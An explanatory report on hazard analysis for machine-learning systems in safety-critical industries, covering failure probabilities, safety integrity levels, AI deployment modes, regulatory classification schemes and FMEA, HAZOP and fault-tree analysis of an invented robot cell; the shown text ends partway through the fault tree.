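# Hazard analysis of AI systems by deployment mode in safety-critical industries

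## What is a hazard analysis, and what is different when the failing part is an AI?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the dangerous states a technical system can get into, their causes, and the safeguards against them. Engineers do one before they build a reactor, refinery, train or infusion pump, and revisit it when the design changes. These are safety-critical systems, meaning that a malfunction can injure users or people nearby, or damage the environment.

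Hazard analysis methods were developed for valves, relays and conventional software, whose intended behaviour was written down in advance. A machine-learning model, the kind of AI that matters most here, gets its behaviour from data. How well the older methods work for such a model depends partly on how it fails and partly on its deployment mode. The deployment mode is how the model's output reaches the physical process, including who or what acts on the output, how fast, and what else can stop a bad outcome.

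### Hazard, risk and safety function

For example, a steel vessel holds gas under pressure. A controller reads a pressure sensor and adjusts an inlet valve to keep the pressure at its set value. If the pressure passes a limit, an alarm sounds and an operator has a few minutes to shut the inlet by hand. If the pressure still climbs, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the gas. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the process industries, uses a pressurised vessel with existing safety systems as a worked example.

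The accident is the loss itself, in which the vessel bursts and hurts someone, and the hazard comes before it. In slides on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands in a system's control structure), Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will cause an accident if it coincides with certain worst-case conditions in its environment. For the vessel, the state is a pressure higher than the shell can withstand, and the worst-case conditions might be a flawed weld and a worker standing nearby. Designers can control the pressure but not who walks past.

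Standards define "hazard" differently. The UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) uses the broader definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a "potential source of harm", under which the compressed gas is a hazard even when everything works. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) also follows the Guide in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The narrower definition is more useful for control systems because an analyst can connect a state such as overpressure to the commands that cause it, including commands from an AI controller.

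A safeguard is anything that lowers the probability or the severity of harm. The alarm and the relief valve lower the probability of a burst, and a blast wall would lower its severity. Some safeguards perform a safety function, which IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, defines as a function intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). Because the event is specific, the relief valve performs a safety function against overpressure but not against a slow leak of toxic gas. The controller's everyday job is production, so it performs no safety function, although its errors can create the need for one.

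The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Risk* divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency traditionally considered only what can go wrong and with what consequences, and added likelihood when it moved to a "risk-informed" approach. For the vessel, the answers might be that the sensor sticks at a low reading and the controller keeps filling, that this happens once in ten years, and that the shell bursts. An engineer can work out much of the first and third answers from the plant itself. Estimating likelihood also requires a failure rate for each part, and an AI causes the most trouble there.

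### Putting a number on a safeguard

A relief valve spends nearly all its life waiting, so its failures per year say little about its worth. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) instead, the chance that the safety function fails when something calls on it. With one safeguard in place, the arithmetic is short:

accident frequency = demand rate × PFD

The result must be below the frequency that society tolerates for that accident. If a second, independent safeguard backs up the first, the result is also multiplied by the second safeguard's PFD.

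*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) works through a case similar to the vessel example. Gas collects in a drum, and an automatic function (a pressure transmitter, a logic unit and an emergency valve) opens the outlet at a set pressure. If the automatic function fails, a mechanical element opens at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency is one hazardous event in 10,000 years, and the mechanical element's implied failure rate is one in 100 demands. With two demands a year, the automatic function may fail on at most one demand in 200. With 20 a year, the limit is one in 2,000.

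IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 sort such requirements into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). IEC 61511 classes a function as "low demand" if the process calls on it no more than once a year, and "high demand" if more often. A continuous function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so it has no separate demands, and failures per hour is the natural measure.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: average probability of dangerous failure per hour |
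|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 allows either measure, and Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on which to choose. The choice matters in their example because, measured by PFD, the rise from two demands a year to twenty moves the automatic function from SIL 2 to SIL 3 with no change to its hardware. The IET guidance warns that an AI outside the safety system may increase the number of demands on it. An AI controller that fails to hold the pressure steady can therefore make an existing protection system inadequate, even if that system hasn't changed.

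For a simple function without redundancy, the PFD is roughly λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and τ is the time between proof tests. The formula divides by two because a failure at a random time goes undetected, on average, for half the interval. In the drum example, the three parts together fail 4.1 times per million hours, so a PFD of one in 200 requires a test about every 2,400 hours.

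That formula is meant for a part that works until it breaks, with a proof test that reveals the break. A trained model that misreads a certain pattern of sensor values has had that fault since it was installed, and it will pass every proof test that lacks the pattern. There is no obvious λ to enter, and nuclear regulators hold that nobody can yet quantify an AI's failure probability. Conventional software doesn't wear out either, so the standards rely on disciplined development, in which engineers trace each requirement into the code and remove faults along the way. Engineers can't trace requirements into a trained model in the same way.

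Defence in depth means placing several successive safeguards, as independent of one another as possible, so that no single failure causes an accident. Sensible designers do this even when one safeguard has a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD). The weakness of this approach is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

### How an AI goes wrong

Functional safety distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. In the definitions that Egawa and Mariani present, a fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, an error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, and a failure is the loss of a required function or its operation in a way other than required. In the vessel example, the fault is corrosion in the sensor, the error is a reading of 8 bar when the true pressure is 12 bar, and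 the failure is that the controller no longer holds the pressure. A technician can find the corrosion and replace the sensor.

An AI can produce an error even when nothing is broken. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its mistakes on example data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US science academies, explains that training rarely eliminates these mistakes, and that even a model with no mistakes on the training data may make them on new data. The report compares a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test on which that score is considered excellent, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because one figure measures wrong labels per image and the other measures dangerous failures over time, and many wrong labels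 endanger nobody. Still, the gap is so wide that counting errors more carefully would not close it.

Accidents happened without a broken part before machine learning. Leveson (2013), introducing the hazard analysis method STPA, observes that many of the causes it identifies involve no failure or unreliability. The vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. Such accidents used to be a special category, but with an AI they are the ordinary case.

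*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), contains the fullest list of the ways AI goes wrong. It points out that the idea of a fault inside a model is contestable, since nobody engineered the behaviour piece by piece. It uses "error" for any behaviour that does not match the design intent.

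Errors also cluster in the abnormal conditions in which a safeguard is needed. A model is least dependable on inputs unlike its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution inputs, and ONR's report gives the failure of neighbouring components as one situation that produces them. A plant runs normally most of the time, so its records contain little about such conditions. The model may also attach a high confidence value to a wrong output. According to the same report, these values are approximations at best and should not be read as probabilities or used in reliability calculations, so a value of 0.97 does not mean three mistakes in a hundred. The National Academies find that existing methods have difficulty telling whether the training data covers a new input, and ONR's report advises against relying heavily on monitors that try. Models can also fail on inputs that look ordinary.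 In one well-known demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice.

A model can go wrong without changing, because the plant around it changes. A new feedstock arrives, deposits narrow a pipe, or a replacement sensor has a slightly different offset, and the data drift away from the data used in training. The IET guidance lists this distribution shift among the generic failure types that an analyst should consider for an AI component, and recommends regular monitoring. Repeating the original tests misses the shift because the model still gives the same outputs on the same inputs, so somebody has to check the model against the plant's current state.

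AI systems can also behave in ways that nobody specified. Assurance of conventional software assumes a complete statement of what the system should do on any input. ONR's report argues that no such statement exists for most AI tasks, and that if someone could write one, ordinary software could probably do the job. Developers start with a broad requirement, such as finding people in an image, and the training data determines the rest. In the IET's example, a system trained on images of people of only one ethnicity may fail to detect others, though no document called for that. An analyst cannot list every failure of a component whose correct behaviour nobody has fully described, so any hazard analysis method that starts from such a list starts from an incomplete one. A system may also pursue its goal correctly but in such an unusual way that an operator mistakes it for a malfunction and intervenes.

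When a large AI model fails, engineers cannot trace a defect in the input through the model to its effect on the output. To correct one mistake, they change the data or the algorithm and usually retrain the model. This alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well, so all the tests need repeating. Tests also prove less than they would for a simpler device. A valve that opens at 10 bar and at 12 bar will very likely open at 11, but a model's output can change abruptly between two inputs that both passed. ONR's report concludes that it is more practical to treat AI failures as random, even though they are in principle systematic, but acknowledges that the knowledge to model them accurately is missing. Analysts therefore lack the failure rate they would need to make use of that approach.

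The last difficulty is that extra copies of a model add no protection against its errors, because they all give the same wrong output on the same input. Two relief valves of the same make can share a manufacturing defect, but they wear at different rates, so a second valve normally does add protection. Training a second copy of the model on a different subset of the data gives it some diversity, but ONR's report calls the effect of such variations unpredictable and considers incomplete requirements and incorrect training data much more significant common causes of failure. Egawa and Mariani list stronger measures, including separate teams, separate labelling rules, different training data and different sensors. Each of these removes one shared cause of failure but may leave others.

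### Fixed models, language models and agents

These problems affect some kinds of AI more than others. The simplest case is a model that developers train once and then freeze, such as one that estimates a pump's remaining life from its vibration. ONR's report notes that such a model, like any software, gives the same output for the same input. Investigators can therefore replay an incident and reproduce the error. This does not make the model safe, because the error recurs whenever the input does, and sensor noise means that a running plant seldom supplies exactly the same input twice. A model that keeps learning in service loses even this reproducibility. Its operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which ONR's report considers infeasible in most cases.

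A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text by continuing its input with statistically likely words. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The typical error is the hallucination, a statement that is fluent, plausible and false. A classifier that sorts weld images into sound and cracked may be biased towards the wrong label, but it can't make any other kind of error. ONR's report says that developers cannot in general eliminate hallucinations from language models, so the wider system has to catch them. Hallucinations are harder to catch than bad sensor readings because a range check doesn't work on a paragraph of maintenance advice.

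A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other software, so that its output triggers actions (a database query, a changed setpoint) and the results become its next input. An early mistake therefore affects every later step, and analysts have to consider sequences of actions rather than the single outputs they would consider for a classifier. Testing one step at a time covers very few of the possible sequences. Failures are also hard to replay, because the databases and equipment the agent acted on have changed by the time anyone investigates.

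### What carries over from older practice

Much of the older practice still applies, including the definition of a hazard. Overpressure is a state of the vessel, whichever component caused it. A wrong output from an AI is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, never the hazard itself, and whether it leads to one depends on the valves, people and procedures around the AI. ONR's report accordingly recommends that analysts consider the entire system that contains the AI before the AI component. This order is also practical, because an engineer can establish that the relief valve is large enough for a fully open inlet without knowing why a controller might open it.

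Using AI also leaves the safety requirements unchanged. The IET guidance says regulators expect any technology used in safety applications to comply with the relevant rules. Where no recognised standard exists, the developer can argue the case from first principles, and where the consequences are severe and the uncertainty is large, the guidance recommends precaution. A relief function that needs a PFD below one in a hundred needs it whether a spring or a neural network performs it. UK practice adds a duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which, according to ONR's report, is likely to rule out AI for certain highly critical functions.

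An AI with a high error rate may still have a place in such industries. The same report gives the example of an AI that searches for an optimal design. It needs to produce only one good design among many failures, provided that conventional evaluation can identify the good one. A relief valve that failed 99 times in 100 would be scrapped, but 99 useless vessel designs in 100 just use up some computing time.

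## Which deployment modes should the analysis distinguish, and why?

An engineer can reject an AI's bad vessel design before the vessel is built. If a model with the same error rate controlled the inlet valve of a running vessel, its errors would affect the process before anyone could reject them. The analyst therefore needs to know how the output reaches the process before deciding how good the model has to be.

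The gas drum that Lundteigen and colleagues analysed illustrates how much the requirement on an AI depends on its deployment mode. If the drum's automatic function (one failure in 200 demands) and its mechanical element (one in 100) are independent, together they fail on one demand in 20,000. The target is one accident in 10,000 years. An AI that runs the drum in normal operation, with both protections in place, can therefore cause two dangerous pressure rises a year and the drum still meets its target. An AI that replaces the automatic function can fail on at most one demand in 200. An AI that runs the drum with no protections can make only one dangerous error in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Removing both protections thus makes the requirement on the same AI 20,000 times stricter.

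### Four tests

Moving an AI from one use to another changes who acts on its output, how much time there is to check that output, which other safeguards remain, and how much reliability the designer claims for the AI.

An AI system's output may go to an engineer writing a report, an operator at a control panel, or a valve actuator. Only the engineer and the operator can refuse a bad output. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on AI in nuclear process control, Bye (2026) considers the system's relation to its user more important than whether anyone can explain the model's inner workings. The testing requirements follow from who or what uses the output, and for what purpose.

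The time available for a check runs from when the output appears to the last moment a correction still helps. Suppose the pressure in a vessel is 2 bar below the danger point and rising by half a bar a minute, which leaves four minutes. An operator who needs one minute to notice, three to compare the AI's reading with a second gauge and one to close the valve will finish a minute too late, so the analysis can't count the check as a safeguard.

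The analyst identifies the other remaining safeguards by assuming that the AI's output is wrong and that a person or system has acted on it. A safeguard counts if it can still prevent the accident and doesn't depend on the same model, sensor or data. For example, a high-pressure trip doesn't count if it takes its reading from the AI's estimate of the pressure.

The last test concerns the safety case, the argument that the plant is safe enough. Bye asks how far this argument relies on the AI, and points out that it may rely on conventional systems instead if they run in parallel. Designers can partly choose how much the safety case relies on the AI, and they have good reason to claim as little as possible for it because nobody can yet quantify its failure probability. They lose that choice when no person has time to check the AI and no other safeguard remains. The plant then relies on the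 AI completely, even if the safety case doesn't mention this.

### Five modes

The five modes used here combine several published schemes, none of which contains exactly these five. The four tests have a different set of answers for each mode.

In offline support, an engineer uses the AI's output in design, maintenance, inspection or licensing work, usually with days or weeks to check it by calculation or physical test. All the plant's safeguards remain in place, unless the work concerns one of them. If the check is good, the analysis need not claim high reliability for the AI. An example is a model that marks suspect places on ultrasonic scans of a vessel's welds for an inspector to examine again.

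Operator advice shortens the time to minutes or seconds. The AI informs the person running the process, who decides and acts. Automatic protection normally remains in place. The claims a safety case makes for the AI depend on those it makes for the operator, because an operator who relies on the advice is only as reliable as the advice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes one such system, whose predictions are meant to help operators understand the situation better.

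In AI control with independent protection, the AI acts on the process directly. People may watch, but the analysis doesn't rely on them to catch each error, because a separate conventional system can bring the process to a safe state. The designer claims that the conventional system is reliable, but claims only that the AI will not trigger it more often than is tolerable. Bye describes a machine-learning agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller could not be used. The tank fits this mode if a conventional switch closes the inlet at a high level regardless of the agent's commands.

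An AI safety function helps prevent or limit an accident, such as a vision system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes within reach. The system's output goes straight to the brakes, with almost no time for a check, and few or no other safeguards would prevent an injury if it failed to detect someone. The designer has to claim a specific reliability for the AI, such as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or a failure rate per hour.

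In autonomous operation, the AI acts and no human can be counted on to intervene in time, because of distance, speed or the lack of any means to take over. Bye gives a remote underground site and the moon as examples of places where a fully autonomous nuclear plant might be acceptable. This mode can overlap with AI control and with the AI safety function, because it depends only on whether people can intervene. For example, an unattended plant with an AI controller and a conventional shutdown system operates autonomously but still has independent protection. Its analysis has to leave out human intervention but may include the shutdown system.

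### The published schemes

The simplest schemes are scales of autonomy, which rank systems by how much people still decide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set one out in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Its four levels are insight (the AI assists human decisions), collaboration (it augments them), operation (the AI decides under human supervision) and full autonomy. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) described the draft's hierarchy as running from Level 1, where people make the decisions, to Level 4, where fully autonomous machines do. The agency's later *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers how the NRC itself will adopt AI. The NRC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for much of what it used to call AI, which affects searches of its website.

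Aviation has a similar scale. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put AI that assists a person at level 1, AI that works in a team with a person at level 2, and advanced automation at level 3. It divided level 3 into systems a person can override (3A) and systems a person can't (3B).

Neither scale accounts for how bad a failure would be. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC added that dimension in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which they describe as principles, not requirements or guidance. They plot autonomy on the horizontal axis and the significance of a failure on the vertical axis, which gives four regions.

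Regions one and two cover AI systems whose failure would have minimal or no direct effect on safety or security. In region one, the AI informs human decisions, and developers may have more freedom in how they deploy it. In region two, the AI makes the decisions, so people may have less time to respond to its faults.

In regions three and four, a failure could significantly affect safety or security. Region three covers systems whose output someone can verify before acting on it, such as tools for designing or maintaining safety systems. The three regulators call for robust verification there because an unnoticed error could still do great damage. In region four, people may be technically able to verify the output but not within a reasonable time, so the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to make up for its failures. The regulators' examples are AI-optimised control and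 protection algorithms.

The four regions show how much is at stake but not where in the plant the AI is used. Bye starts from location, with a "control loop" that contains every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time. Simple controllers, such as one that holds the level of a tank, are at its centre. The safety loop around them shuts the plant down in an emergency, a role in which the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment. The control room comes next, where an AI might filter alarms or suggest a diagnosis. Another path bypasses the control room, for a plant that an AI runs by itself. Maintenance, design and the review of past events lie outside the loop, where the users are engineers who have more time to think through what an output implies.

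Bye also answers the NRC's three risk questions separately for the tank-level agent. Confining the agent to a few known inputs and outputs makes thorough testing possible, which addresses what can go wrong and how likely it is. The back-up safety systems deal with the consequences. This is the reasoning behind AI control with independent protection. It is more convincing on consequences than on likelihood, because even with few inputs, a tank can produce combinations of level, flow and temperature that nobody tested.

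The process and machinery industries classify AI from the opposite direction, by its distance from the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example of a classification with six usage levels:

- A1: the AI is inside a safety-related system and can make the system's decisions automatically.
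- A2: the AI is inside such a system but can't decide automatically, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- B1: developers use the AI only to develop a safety-related system, and the function they develop can decide automatically.
- B2: developers use the AI in the same way, but the function can't decide automatically.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand rate.
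- D: the AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour.

A second axis sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make it adequately safe. Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods are known. One product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

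The class and usage level together determine what a developer can do. Existing standards apply to Class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. TR 5469 offers nothing for Class III at those levels and allows it only at level D, where conventional risk reduction is enough for all three classes. The scheme also restricts learning in service to level D, so a model at any other level must stop learning before installation.

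Read strictly, this leaves no route for a Class III controller whose errors raise the demand rate, even with a perfectly good relief valve behind it. Such a controller sits at level C, and it would have to reach level D by showing that it doesn't affect the safety function at all. There is some room for argument, since the table is only an example and level C also includes AI whose failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. But a developer who plans to put a deep neural network in charge of a process can't assume that independent protection settles the matter under TR 5469. (The report also describes architectural patterns for keeping an AI's output within safe limits.)

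The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to succeed TR 5469, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. The project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI, and AI as a tool to design, develop and verify safety functions. Verification is new, since TR 5469 mentions only design and development. Part 1 is meant for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. All three parts were still in progress in late May 2026, according to the secretary of the responsible IEC committee (Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, slides for a workshop in the United States). The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial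 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

### How the schemes fit the five modes

| Mode | Region (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) | Place in the plant (Bye) | Usage level (TR 5469) | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline support | 1 or 3 | Outside the control loop | B1 or B2; C if it affects the demand rate | NRC 1 or 2; EASA 1 |
| Operator advice | 1 or 3 | Control room | Usually C | NRC 1 or 2; EASA 1 or 2 |
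| AI control with independent protection | 2 or 4 | Inner controllers, with the safety loop around them | C; D if segregation is sufficient | NRC 3 or 4; EASA 2 or 3A |
| AI safety function | 4 | Safety loop | A1; A2 for diagnostics | No clear equivalent |
| Autonomous operation | 2 or 4 | Path that bypasses the control room | None of its own | NRC 4; EASA 3B |

The worst mismatch is in region four, which groups an AI controller backed by a sound shutdown system with an AI that is itself the shutdown system. The three regulators do mention the difference, since they ask for either an AI that works properly or other components that mitigate its failure. In the drum example, the figure for the controller is two dangerous errors a year, while the figure for the shutdown system is one failure in 200 demands. A hazard analysis needs to treat the two as separate modes.

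Another reason operator advice is hard to classify is that the horizontal axis is based on the assumption that people have time to verify what an AI tells them if it only informs them. This is usually true of a design tool, but an operator may have only 30 seconds to act on a diagnosis. In that case, the AI belongs in region three based on its autonomy but in region four based on the operator's ability to check the diagnosis.

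TR 5469 does not cover some offline uses of AI. It covers AI in safety functions and in their development, but explicitly provides no method for AI in inherently safe design or in information for users. An AI that helps design the relief system's logic is at level B1 or B2, but no usage level clearly applies to an AI that calculates the thickness of the vessel's wall, where an error may be just as dangerous. Autonomous operation also has no level of its own, because the levels depend on how close the AI is to the safety function, and an AI that nobody can interrupt may be close to it or far from it.

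Bye's account is closest to the five modes, but it assumes a plant with a control room, which cars and infusion pumps don't have. The four tests are useful for such cases because they don't depend on the plant's layout.

### Objections

A system's deployment mode can change with how it is used. Bye gives the example of a language model that searches reports of past events. While engineers use it to look for improvements, it is outside the control loop, and Bye sees no regulatory concern. If someone connects it to an advisory system in the control room, or to a centre where experts adjust the process remotely, it influences the plant in real time and needs the same treatment as any other advisory system. Belliardi adds that AI agents can change roles, which undermines safety methods that assume fixed roles. An advisory system also effectively controls the process if the operator accepts every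 recommendation, even if the software stays the same.

These examples are a reason not to give a product one permanent label, but its uses can still be classified. The event-search tool is dangerous when nobody notices that its use has changed. When a system moves between modes, the change itself needs further analysis, and analysts can recognize the change only if they can tell the modes apart.

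A more fundamental objection is that hazards belong to the whole system, so a good system-level analysis shouldn't require sorting deployments into modes first. In STPA, for instance, analysts start from the hazards and then diagram every controller, human or machine, with its commands and feedback. The diagram already shows who acts on the AI's output. Bye raises the related question of whether analysts should treat the human and the AI as one system, but leaves it open.

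This objection is largely right about the order of work. The analyst has to study the plant to know how much time there is for a check and which safeguards remain, so a sketch of the system has to come before sorting by deployment mode. The modes become useful afterwards, when the analyst has found that a wrong output contributes to a hazard and has to decide what evidence about the AI is enough. A list of unsafe commands doesn't specify that evidence. Bye makes a similar point about a session at the NRC's March 2026 conference, where speakers proposed that AI redefines operational boundaries. Bye argues that engineers should define the boundaries first and then set requirements for each according to the risk.

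The remaining objection is that a system's autonomy does not indicate how serious the consequences of its failure would be. A robot that handles material in a sealed glove box may act entirely by itself, yet CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider that the risk of damage to the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to workers. In their turbine example, an AI with no authority to act analyses maintenance data and recommends dropping some tasks. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor. This increases the nuclear risk because the reactor's safety systems face more demands than they should.

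This objection has no good answer, and a mode should never replace an assessment of severity. The objection applies less to the five modes than to a pure autonomy scale, because two of the tests concern the remaining safeguards and the claimed reliability. But the analyst must still estimate harm separately for each hazard, and a severe hazard in offline support can require more work than a trivial one in autonomous operation.

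### Mixed cases

Many AI systems have several uses at once. The analysis should cover every path by which the output can reach the process, and the most demanding path should set the requirements. Bye applies the same logic to the event-search tool, whose requirements rise as soon as one of its outputs reaches the control room.

The analyst lists everyone and everything that receives the output, and follows each route until it ends or changes the physical process. Some routes are unintended, such as when an operator copies a number from an engineering report into a setpoint. For each route, the analyst applies the four tests and estimates the severity of the worst outcome. For software tools, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest asking whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify the output by other means. The weld-scanning model can't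 introduce a crack, but if it misses one, an inspector who examines only the marked places won't find it.

Suppose a model estimates the condition of the emergency valve on the gas drum. The control room displays the estimate as a coloured symbol, and operators use it only to call a technician when it turns red. A maintenance engineer uses the same estimate to decide how often to test the automatic function. Because the estimate is good, the engineer doubles the test interval from 2,400 to 4,800 hours. If the model is wrong and the valve is no better than before, the formula λτ/2 gives a PFD of about one in 100 instead of one in 200. The expected accident frequency rises from one in 10,000 years to about one in 5,000, and no alarm sounds, because the plant looks the same. Nuclear risk analysts have long known that ordinary maintenance can cause latent failures of this kind.

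The offline path is more demanding here, even though operator advice seems closer to the hazard. The order of the five modes is therefore only a rough guide to how demanding each one is. An analyst who examined only the highest-numbered mode would have tested the symbol on the screen but overlooked the test interval.

The most demanding path sets the minimum requirements, but paths that share a model can require more. If the same estimate drives an automatic controller and appears on the operator's display, an error that misleads the controller also looks like a normal reading to the operator. The analyst then can't count the operator as an independent check on the controller, even if the operator has plenty of time to intervene.

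Designers can also lower the requirements by removing a path, either by keeping the valve estimate out of the controller or by letting the model shorten the test interval but never lengthen it. Both measures depend on the confinement holding, and Bye notes that the criteria for calling a system confined are still unsettled. Even so, engineers can inspect a data connection or a maintenance rule directly.

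## Which existing hazard analysis methods can find AI failures?

An AI's deployment mode determines how strong the evidence about it has to be, but analysts still have to find out how the AI could cause an accident. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) puts the number of methods in industrial use for this at over 100, although analysts regularly apply only a few.

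Four common methods can find AI failures: failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), fault tree analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They tend to find different failures. FMEA and fault trees work best when something breaks, HAZOP when a signal departs from its intended value, and STPA when a command is unsafe in its context. None of them gives the probability that the AI itself will fail.

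### The robot cell

The following invented example is small enough to analyze with all four methods. An industrial robot with an electromagnetic gripper moves 20-kilogram steel parts inside a fence. Technicians enter through an open gateway to clear jams, and site rules require them to press a stop button first.

A camera above the cell takes ten images a second. A classifier trained on human-labelled photographs marks each image "occupied" or "clear". If the label is "occupied", a safety controller cuts power to the arm and gripper. It restores power when the label has been "clear" for three seconds and someone at the panel outside presses a reset button. A lamp on the panel is green whenever the label is "clear".

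The classifier is an AI safety function because its label has to stop the robot when a technician forgets to press the stop button. The system also advises the operator through a lamp that depends on the same label.

### FMEA

In an FMEA, the analyst lists the functions of each component, the ways each function can go wrong (its failure modes), and the causes and effects. In the version that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied to AI, the analyst also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the highest numbers get attention first. Three rows for the robot cell, with invented scores, might look like this:

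| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of the power switch weld shut | Wear | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Camera keeps sending an old image | Software fault | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Classifier labels an occupied cell "clear" | Posture or clothing rare in the training data | 10 | 2 to 6 | 9 | 180 to 540 |

In practice, an analyst could take the occurrence scores for the switch and the camera from maintenance records, but no such records exist for a new classifier in a new cell. The classifier's failure to detect a person ranks below welded contacts if its occurrence score is 2, and far above them if the score is 6.

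"Wrong label" is also too broad a failure mode to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers questions that divide it into narrower ones. For the robot cell, the accuracy question is whether the classifier does as well with people who crouch as with people who stand. The bias question is whether its mistakes share a pattern, such as involving people in dark overalls. The stability question is whether a small change, such as a flickering light, flips the label, and the robustness question is whether performance falls gradually or suddenly when steam blurs the images. The paper also includes questions about how the system handles uncertainty and whether it gives the same answer to the same input, which matters more for a language model than for a fixed classifier. Each answer can yield a testable failure mode, but the list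 still includes only failures that somebody has thought of.

FMEA is less effective at finding hazards in which no component fails. Suppose a technician kneels behind the parts table, outside the camera's view. The images show no person, so "clear" is the right label for them. The lamp turns green, a colleague presses reset, and the controller restores power as designed. The arm then hits the technician. An experienced analyst might well think of the blind spot, but listing component failures doesn't lead to it.

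### HAZOP

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. As *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains, its premise is that dangerous events come from deviations from the design or operating intention. A team from several disciplines looks for these deviations with a list of guide words. For the classifier, the intention might be "a label that matches the state of the cell, every tenth of a second", and four guide words give these deviations:

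- No: no label arrives because the camera has lost power. The controller should treat a missing label as "occupied".
- More: the classifier produces more "occupied" labels than there are people, perhaps because a jacket hangs on the fence. The robot stops for nothing, and technicians look for a way to bypass the camera.
- Late: the label arrives 0.4 seconds after the image. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time, before it has begun to brake.
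- Other than: the label is "clear" although someone is inside.

The last deviation, a wrong label, is the dangerous one, and the team will struggle to list its causes. When a chemical engineer applies "other than" to a pipe, it usually means the wrong fluid, and the plant drawings show where that fluid could come from. A wrong label can come from a posture, a reflection in the steel, a new floor colour or something nobody has noticed. The team can still decide how the controller should respond to a wrong label, whatever its cause.

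The technician behind the table counts as a deviation only if the team words the intention as a label that matches the cell, rather than one that matches the image. The guide word "other than" then covers the blind spot. The team also has to agree on what "occupied" means. A hand reaching through the gateway may or may not count, and if the people who labelled the training photographs had no rule for it, the classifier's behaviour in that case is unpredictable. HAZOP is therefore a good way to find gaps in an AI's specification, even though the specification cannot be made complete.

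### Fault tree

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction to FMEA. The analyst starts from one accident or hazard and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen, and under an OR gate, any one is enough. For the robot cell, the tree might be:

- Top event: the robot keeps moving after a person has walked in. This requires both of the following (AND gate):
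  - a technician walks in without pressing the stop button;
  - the power stays on, for any one of these reasons (OR gate):
    - the classifier labels the technician's images "clear";
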